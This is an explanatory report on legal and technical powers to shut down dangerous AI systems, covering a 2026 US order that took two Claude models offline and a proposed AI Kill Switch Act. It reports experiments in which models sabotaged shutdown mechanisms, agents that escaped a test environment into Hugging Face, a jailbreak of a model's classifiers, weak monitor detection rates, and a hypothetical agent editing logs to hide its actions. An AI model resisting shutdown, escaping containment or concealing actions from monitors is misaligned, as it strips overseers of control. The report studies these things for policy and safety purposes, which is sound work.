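# Who may shut down a dangerous AI system: legal standing, emergency powers and self-help

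## What an emergency shutdown is and who stops harmful AI systems now

An emergency shutdown means halting an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is already in operation, or sharply limiting what it can do, because it poses a serious and urgent danger. Shutdown has become more important with the rise of AI agents, which are systems built around a language model that run code, send messages, place orders and move money, sometimes for hours with little human supervision. An agent that goes wrong keeps acting until someone stops it. Engineers have worked for years on how to shut AI systems down, and lawyers and legislators later began asking who has the right to do it.

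Two events in the summer of 2026 made that question pressing. In June, a US government order led the developer Anthropic to take two of its Claude models offline for everyone. In July, Hugging Face, a private company that hosts AI models and data, fought off an intrusion by agents that OpenAI was testing. The government order was an export-control measure, and Hugging Face's response was its own security work. As the legal scholar Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026), neither relied on a law made for AI.

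Much of the difficulty arises because the person who sees the danger, the person with the legal power to stop it and the person with the technical means are often three different people. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order its medicines. Late one Saturday, a pharmacist notices that the agent has begun cancelling insulin orders, but she has no administrator's account with which to stop it. The hospital's operations director may suspend the agent under the contract with its vendor, but he is asleep and would need the pharmacist to explain the problem. The agent's program runs on servers that the vendor rents from a cloud company, and the language model behind it runs on the servers of a developer in another country. An engineer at either company could cut the agent off in a minute, but neither engineer knows that anything is wrong.

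### The terms, and four questions

The pharmacist needs standing, a recognised entitlement to start a shutdown. She has it if the duty manager must act on her alarm, but not if her message sits in a queue until Monday. Courts use the word more narrowly, to mean that a claimant has a sufficient stake in the dispute to sue. A diabetic patient who missed a dose probably has such a stake, while a citizen who read about the case in the newspaper probably does not.

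Shutdown authority is the legal power to decide that a system must stop. Capacity to stop is the technical ability to halt all or part of it. Here the director has the authority and the engineers have the capacity. Either can exist without the other. The director's decision changes nothing until someone with access carries it out, and an engineer who stops the system on a hunch may put his company in breach of contract. Someone with no authority can also gain capacity through the software. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

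A trigger is the event or evidence that must exist before anyone may order a stop. One cancelled insulin order could be the correction of a duplicate, but ten in an hour, with a day's stock left, would suggest a more serious problem. Someone has to set the threshold beforehand or make the judgement during the emergency. They could order a false stop, which halts a system that was not dangerous, or make a missed stop, which leaves a dangerous one running. A false stop at the hospital could harm patients, because the same agent orders the antibiotics. The hospital could decide in advance that the duty manager may suspend the agent without calling anyone. That would be a pre-authorised power, which law or contract grants before an emergency so that its holder need not seek permission during it.

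Suppose nobody answers the phone. The pharmacist rings the wholesaler and reorders the insulin by hand, and the wholesaler blocks the agent's account on its own ordering site. Both have used self-help, which means acting to prevent a harm yourself, without an order from a court or a public authority. Both very probably acted lawfully. If the pharmacist's husband had broken into the cloud company's building and pulled out cables, that would also have been self-help, but he could have expected to be prosecuted.

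On Monday the vendor asks who stopped its product and why. This is a question about legitimacy, which is what gives those subject to a power reason to accept its use. If the hospital can produce a contract clause, a log of the cancellations, the name of the person who decided and a way to challenge the decision, the vendor has reason to accept the stop even if the alarm was false. It has much less reason if the hospital can show only that someone had the password, even if the alarm was correct.

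Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine: (1) what can people stop, at which point, how fast, and with what damage from the stop itself; (2) who may stop it, and over whose objection; (3) what evidence is enough; and (4) whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop? The first three correspond roughly to capacity, authority and trigger. The fourth overlaps with standing but is broader, because a hospital might let the pharmacist raise the alarm and then give her view no weight against the vendor's. Perez is right that the phrase "kill switch" draws attention to the first question and away from the other three, though the first is also hard to answer.

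### Where to halt a running system

To cancel a hospital's order with a wholesaler, a language model must output a request that an ordinary program with access to the hospital's account carries out. Perez rightly emphasizes that conventional measures against the program, such as revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, will block the action whatever the model outputs. He identifies six places where a halt can take effect, each with a shortcoming.

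| Where the halt takes effect | Who usually controls it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's developer | Other systems may still carry out instructions already issued |
| The agent's access to tools and services, including its accounts and credentials | The deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work) | The program may retry, pick another tool or find another route |
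| The server that runs the agent's program | The deployer or a cloud provider | Someone can start the program again elsewhere, and the model stays available to every other customer |
| The servers that run the model | The model's developer | The program keeps running, with requests to its tools already sent |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not whether the chips run |
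| The electricity supply | The utility or the data centre | A power cut may corrupt the logs, and it undoes nothing outside the building |

Perez notes that the Hugging Face intrusion revealed a site missing from this list, the shared channel the agents used to communicate with one another.

If the cloud company shuts down the server running the hospital's program at eleven o'clock, the cancellations that the wholesaler has already received still stand. A job that the agent scheduled for midnight on another service may still run, and any sub-agents (agents that it started itself) may carry on too. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with agents under test, adds that stopping an agent can set off new activity. It proposes a shutdown controller that uses a record of everything the agent has started to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and withdraw access. The controller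 cannot recall messages that have already been sent. The agents must not be able to alter the records or the controls. Where the records have gaps, the controller cannot tell which tasks belong to the faulty agent and may have to interrupt unrelated work as well.

An agent can also remain a dormant threat after an administrator revokes its access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from deprovisioning, which permanently removes its identity and entitlements. After revocation alone, the agent may keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other systems. Because agents can delegate authority to further agents, one compromised identity can affect all of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes deriving every credential from a parent, so that cancelling the parent also invalidates the credentials of all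 the sub-agents down the chain. This would work without the agent's cooperation, but any password the agent had obtained outside the scheme would presumably remain valid.

At common law, a principal ends an agent's authority by revoking it, which is a separate act from locking the agent out. The hospital may need to do both, because if it only declares that the software no longer acts on its behalf, the software will keep sending the wholesaler plausible orders.

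If someone, or the system itself, has copied a model to machines elsewhere, cutting the power at the original site leaves the copies running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls last-resort shutdown relatively straightforward, technically, if the AI systems are contained in data centres, and it treats locating rogue systems and limiting their spread as separate tasks. Even without stray copies, powerful systems run across many computers at once, which is why Axios says in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that there is no single plug to pull.

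An AI system may also resist being shut down. Perez reviews experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs in order to finish a task. Telling the models to permit shutdown did not reliably help. When the researchers moved that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's message, most models became more likely to resist. These situations are contrived, and models often suspect a test. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios, the rate of resistance was about 16 per cent. Even if resistance is uncommon, a shutdown has to rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, such as closing an account, because a model may not follow an instruction to stop.

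All of these sites are technical, but Gillian Hadfield (2023) described a legal one in *Building an Off Switch for AI*, a talk given well before the present bills. Governments would keep a register of the most powerful models and make it illegal to sell, buy or give away the services of an unregistered model. To switch a model off, an official would remove it from the register. Banks, customers and business partners would then have to refuse it, much as employers must turn away a worker without a valid visa. Hadfield argued that a state with few inspectors could still enforce this rule because thousands of compliance departments would do the checking, though she conceded that people would try to cheat. The scheme offers a way to enforce a stop against firms with billions at stake, but it works through markets and investment, so it would act too slowly to help the hospital on Saturday night.

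### Throttling, suspension and full shutdown

Halts also vary in degree. Throttling leaves the system running but limits its speed or range: the hospital's agent might be limited to five orders an hour, or barred from cancelling orders. Suspension stops the activity but preserves the system and its records, so that work can resume after an inspection. A full shutdown ends every process, withdraws every credential and takes the system out of service. For the hospital, a throttle that blocks cancellations but allows new orders is clearly the best of the three, provided that someone understands the fault well enough to choose it. People who do not understand the fault will tend to choose a full shutdown, with all its side effects.

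The scope of a shutdown is a separate choice from its degree. The software company MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. MuleSoft claims that its product enforces the halt even if the agent tries to evade it.

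Developers are also building systems to detect when an AI should be stopped. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI introduced an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within thirty minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, and that the company aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. But a shutdown that depends on monitoring will often not happen if the monitoring is as unreliable as Anthropic found its own to be. Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test with forty simulated attacks, designed for the purpose and each run ten times. The monitoring missed twenty of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

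Response times also vary widely. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA says one of its hardware designs can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of the agent trying to leave its boundary. A human team that responds within thirty minutes is quick, but an agent can send many orders in that time.

### What has stopped harmful systems so far

Perez also tried to measure who stops harmful AI systems in practice. He used the May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. It held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each code the other 1,400 without seeing the other's answers. For each incident, the models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything)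 stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. He excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system.

The 80 per cent is a share of reported harms, so it can't be used to estimate the odds that a dangerous system will escape a stop. Under the coding rules, a withdrawal after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The incident counts as unstopped, although the mall docked its robots within days. The database is also a collection of things that went wrong. If a pharmacist catches a faulty agent early and gets someone to switch it off, the case won't make the news and is unlikely to enter the database.

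Something stopped the system in 241 incidents. The most common mechanism was a private decision, with companies and other private bodies withdrawing systems in 76 cases. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 within a day after it began to post racist messages. Agencies or executive officials ordered 58 stops, such as the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension of Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021. Courts ordered 41, of which 28 rested on public law and 13 on private claims. Platforms, cloud companies and other infrastructure providers cut systems off in 34 cases. Technical stops built into the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, were the least common, with 32 cases. Not all of these stops were emergencies. For example, one of the 41 court orders was a 2020 Italian ruling that the delivery company Deliveroo had to change an algorithm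 that ranked its riders unfairly.

Perez found that a stop was possible, at least in principle, in all 972 of the remaining incidents. In 340 of them a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632 no stop was available, because the technology was missing in 126 cases and legal or institutional authority in 506. His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It influenced bail and sentencing in American courts for years after researchers had documented its errors and racial skew, mainly because no institution had the task of reviewing, suspending or withdrawing it.

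"Missing authority" here means that nobody else could require the owner of a system to shut it down in these cases. The owner can usually switch off its own product without asking anyone. The two models differed on whether a stop was available, or only possible, when an operator could have shut its system down but had no duty to. Their answers disagreed on 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available, which goes against his own thesis that the missing element is authority.

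A coding rule raises more doubt about the result for the 506 cases. It classed harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, especially deepfakes, as legal gaps, on the reasoning that the main things missing were a duty to remove the material and a remedy that works across borders. In 249 of the 506 cases, both models cited that rule to explain their answer. But according to the coding instrument, nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, which looks like a technical gap. If those 249 cases are counted as technical gaps, the legal share drops from 80 per cent to about 41. If they are excluded, it is about 67. Perez publishes a milder test, which reverses only the 78 cases where the models disagreed and the rule settled the answer. The legal share is then 68 to 77 per cent. The claim that authority is missing more often than technology is therefore fairly well supported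 outside the deepfake cases, but within them it is largely an assumption of the method.

Agreement between the two models was modest. In about 80 per cent of incidents they agreed on what stopped the system, and in about 60 per cent they agreed on feasibility. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, although it tends to be low when one answer dominates, as "no stop" does here. Perez settled some of the disputes himself. He also re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, and changed five. The paper is still a preprint. Its count of unstopped incidents seems the most reliable part. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 82.6 per cent had no stop.

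The result on missing pieces reverses for agentic systems. In 30 of Perez's 35 agentic incidents where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was technical. Physical harms show a similar pattern, with 51 technical gaps out of 64. Perez did not preregister this breakdown, and it depends on labels for autonomy and type of harm that the models applied less consistently than the main codes. His definition of "agentic" also includes self-driving cars and the robot in the mall. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involve vehicles, 8 involve robots, and 6 involve software agents, the class that includes the hospital's ordering system. Six cases are very few on which to base a rule about software agents.

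Autonomous systems were stopped in 32 per cent of their 120 incidents, compared with 23 per cent for systems that assist a human decision and 18 per cent for the rest. Institutions may be warier of autonomous systems, or the systems may be more dangerous, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Only two incidents in the whole set were recorded as a system resisting its own stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a San Francisco police officer in 2022. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers in 2025 after its operators had first tried to correct it. Neither looks much like a system deliberately trying to avoid shutdown. But the database copy dates from May 2026, so it does not cover the incident two months later in which OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face.

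## The June 2026 US order that took two Claude models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Fable ran behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that screened each request and sent any that involved cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

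Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that his researchers had got round those safeguards. Nolan (2026) wrote in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that they had used a series of prompts to obtain information about cyberattacks that Fable should have withheld. This technique is called a jailbreak.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks early that day in which the administration tried to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic says the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. Both accounts may be accurate. The deadline was given orally, and Anthropic let it pass. The written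 order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or making it available to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. It did not require Anthropic to switch anything off. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes the order's threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply.

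### How a rule about access became a shutdown

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because that was the only way it could be sure of complying. Its other models stayed online.

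The government claimed authority over foreign users, but Anthropic could stop the models only for everyone at once. An American customer in Ohio therefore lost access to Fable under a rule that did not apply to her. The order had this effect even though export control law contains no general power to stop Americans from using an American product at home.

Commerce could have issued a narrower order by giving Anthropic time to build nationality checks, limiting the restriction to particular countries, or demanding a block on the technique that Amazon had found. Instead, the restriction applied even to close allies, and President Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch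 for Frontier AI* that restricting staff access could shut out some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

The best defence of the order's breadth is that nobody had time to draft a narrower one. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A temporary stop for that purpose would make sense if Fable gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere, but the two sides disagreed about whether it did.

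### What the bypass showed

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sets out the government's case as presented by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable, and Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the fault or withdraw the model. In his account, the order was a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

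Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As the company understood it, the technique essentially meant asking Fable to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the US government, had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable.

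Anthropic published fuller results on 30 June. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. The results also showed that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

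Anthropic had a stake in the results of these tests, but they measured the right thing, how much the bypass added to what an attacker could already do. The government published no competing results. A stronger argument for the government would have been that one successful bypass shows the safeguards are weak, and that the next might release abilities no other public model has. Anthropic had conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. But every developer's safeguards have this weakness, so the argument justifies stopping Fable and not its competitors only if the abilities behind Fable's safeguards were much more dangerous. Anthropic's own description of Mythos suggests that they were, at least in cybersecurity.

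Officials gave several reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

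At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, denied that the decision had rested on a phone call. He said the government had assessed the risk itself, and that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had done this work (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers seem to have given the decision little support, though Anthropic does not say whether they had reached this view by 12 June.

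More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no jailbreak, only the request "fix this code". He still thought that the White House needs the power to demand a model's withdrawal and that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked. In his view, a developer should give officials some deference when they assert an emergency, and argue about the evidence afterwards. That is a reasonable rule for a stop lasting a day or two, but it becomes harder to accept as the stop continues and the evidence stays private.

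Anthropic agreed that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the power to come from a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for such a power, with third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism. Favouritism was a concern because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary celebrated the new order by recalling that decision, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. This doesn't prove retaliation, but the suspicion would have been easier to test if the government had published its criteria and applied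 them to every developer.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods and technology with both civil and military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, which treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). BIS may also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The letter takes effect without public consultation.

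BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Rozenshtein wrote before the text of the letter was public. He found the legal framework plausible on its face and separated three things that Commerce might be trying to control:

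- *The model's weights.* These are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. They fit export law best. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would reach only the company's foreign staff.
- *Dangerous outputs.* The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might qualify.
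- *Any use of the running model.* This is the broadest reading and the hardest to defend, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the letter targeted the models themselves and did not mention individual outputs. The government's case against ordinary customers therefore depends largely on treating access to a model as a "release" of its technology. A customer who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the weights, architecture or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. BIS also issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced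 AI Models* (2026) reports that companies have relied widely on those opinions, which are still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce's best counterargument rests on distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If a rival can extract a model's abilities through ordinary use, then use starts to resemble a transfer of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering conventional software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules expressly exclude that version from deemed exports. The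 comparison is good, though distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code.

The order also seems to have combined the speed of one provision that Lutnick cited with the breadth of the other. The first allows "is informed" letters where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in listed countries. It is quick to use, but it does not obviously support a restriction on a Canadian law firm. The second allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. It is broader, but the U.S. Code provides for an interagency process to identify such technologies. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed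 the required steps. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one. That may be a good answer under the first provision, but it does not settle whether Commerce could use the second without a review.

On this evidence the legal basis was respectable for foreign employees who could reach the weights and weak for customers.

### What a court could have reviewed

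Lawsuits challenging a US agency's decision usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside arbitrary or poorly reasoned decisions. The U.S. Code exempts export control functions from the Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review, with narrow exceptions. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded their statutory authority or violated the Constitution. A court could therefore have decided whether access is an export, but would have had little power to decide whether the bypass was dangerous.

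One customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Legion is an American company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform on Fable. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that Fable and its outputs were informational materials, which Congress has shielded from some economic controls. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore did not rule on the legal questions.

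A shutdown of under three weeks can easily end before a court rules, so review inside the government matters more in such cases. The departments of State, Defense and Energy examine ordinary licence applications, but they did not have to approve this letter.

### Other powers that officials might use

If export control law is a poor fit, the government might turn to other statutes, such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. The Act fits AI services better than export law in one respect, because the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Harvard Law Review essay considers it an even weaker basis for the Fable order. The Act bars controls on informational materials, which might include a model's answers. An existing emergency declaration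 on communications technology also seems an unlikely basis, since it was meant to keep out risky foreign imports. The Act would be more convincing as authority to cut off a named foreign buyer than to withdraw a model worldwide.

The Defense Production Act lets the president prioritise defence contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Officials could try to argue that this includes taking computing power away from a dangerous model, but the Act is designed to secure supplies, and using it for a shutdown would require a very broad reading. Section 706 of the Communications Act does let the president close facilities for wire communication, but only after he has proclaimed a state or threat of war. That condition would rule it out in most AI emergencies, and a court would also have to accept that a data centre running a model is such a facility.

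Perez notes that Executive Order 14,409, which Trump signed on 2 June, does not specify who may order a deployment halted, and that it expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for the development of new models. The order directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers may show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. It also directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but a prosecution comes after the damage and leaves the system running.

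In peacetime, none of these powers clearly allows officials to halt a model that an American company runs for American users. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July partly to create such a power.

### How the models came back

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" with the government and that adequate safeguards were in place for some organisations to use Mythos. Those organisations could give access to their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff regained access. Lutnick left the restriction on Fable in place and, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, reserved the right to change the terms. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

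The less protected model therefore came back first, but only for a short list of trusted users. This makes sense if the main concern was who might obtain the model's abilities. It also shows that the government could tailor access once it had time.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. If Anthropic was right that the bypass revealed nothing special, the classifier added little safety while inconveniencing programmers. The company also promised earlier government access to powerful new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

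It is unclear which of these steps satisfied the government. The four House members had asked Lutnick what criteria would lead him to end the restriction, who would decide, and on what timetable. Neither of his letters set a public test that Anthropic could pass. By contrast, aviation regulators published the changes they required before the Boeing 737 MAX could return to service. Without such a list, outsiders cannot tell whether a dangerous product has become safe or the company has only become more cooperative, and a government can use the delay to obtain concessions that have little to do with the original fault.

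Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging future cases and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure, though others could presumably discover it easily because it is a request to fix some code. A scale like this could supply the trigger that was missing in June. However, the current proposal guides how developers respond and does not specify when a government should order a shutdown. The companies writing it also have products to sell.

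### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, without being ordered to. On 26 June, the day Mythos began to return, it gave the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the coming weeks. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July. Perez describes OpenAI as complying under protest and traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements dating back to 2024.

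This was a delay rather than an emergency shutdown, because the public had never had access to GPT-5.6. No business had built its product on the model, so the delay was less disruptive than Anthropic's withdrawal, which interrupted work already under way. Officials who doubt a model's safeguards do much less damage if they raise the problem before release, which is a good argument for early testing.

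A request also has disadvantages. The government need not cite a statute or state its reasons, and a customer has no order to challenge in court, whereas Legion had one. OpenAI could refuse the government's request, but it is doubtful how freely, because two weeks earlier it had seen a competitor lose its newest product to the Fable order within hours of refusing. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary pre-release review is after that episode, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the order as the preclearance regime that the president had disclaimed. That description is not quite exact, since Anthropic had already released Fable without needing a licence. But Kessler told the House in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the voluntary path.

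## Bills in the United States and Britain that would let government order a shutdown

In June, the Commerce Department had to stretch its export rules to restrict a commercial AI model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a purpose-built power to order a developer to shut down a system after a serious incident. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Members of both Houses of the British Parliament tried to add a similar power, aimed mainly at data centres, to a cybersecurity bill. Both proposals would authorise the power in advance and let one member of the government decide when to use it.

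### What the American bill would require of developers

H.R. 9917 applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. The bill covers a company that runs such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The vendor that sold the hospital its ordering agent would almost certainly earn too little to be covered, but the developer of the model behind the agent might well qualify.

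Both thresholds leave gaps. The bill would not cover a company that sells its first powerful model in January until the following January, because only the previous year's revenue counts. If cloud prices halve, a developer can use twice as much computing power before the cost reaches $100 million. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year, so the department could close these gaps without a new act of Congress.

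The work would fall to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps defend computer networks and essential services. Its rules would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use that poses a risk, and shut the whole system down.

The bill also describes graduated responses for companies to use when there is evidence of a credible risk. They could throttle a system by slowing its output, limiting access or reducing its computing power. They could disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down, and they could move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must consider requiring these graduated responses but could choose to require only a simple on-off switch.

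### When the Secretary could order a stop

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any one of four events would qualify:

- Someone or something sabotages, or interferes with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
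- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second event requires harm. On a literal reading, the Secretary could issue an order because a coding agent hid a deleted file from a monitor. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

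In another respect the trigger is narrow, because the incident must already have happened. If CISA learned on Friday that a system was likely to disable a power grid on Sunday, the Secretary could not order a stop without finding that one of the four events had already occurred. An early act of concealment might supply the grounds, but a forecast alone would not. The Attorney General could sue to prevent an imminent violation, but only a company's breach of its duties under the bill counts as a violation. That power would not cover a dangerous system whose company had met those duties.

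When they introduced the bill, the sponsors pointed to the June withdrawal of the Claude models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. But the bill would probably not have authorised that withdrawal, because nobody had shown that Amazon's bypass had led to deaths or large losses and, by Anthropic's account, Fable had done what a user asked rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

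### The bill applied to an invented incident

Suppose the vendor sells its ordering agent to 300 hospitals. The developer of the underlying model spent $400 million on computing power and earned $3 billion from the model last year. On a Saturday evening the agents begin cancelling insulin orders to keep the hospitals under budget, and they edit the log that the vendor's monitoring software reads, but no patient has died.

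The bill covers the developer but not the vendor. Editing the log is a covered incident because it conceals an action from a monitoring mechanism. The case would be much harder if the agents had cancelled the orders openly, mistaking them for duplicates. They would then have been pursuing the intended goal badly, and the Secretary might have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage before using the power. The power can depend on whether an agent is misdirected or mistaken. Engineers working on a Saturday night may be unable to tell which it is, particularly from an edited log.

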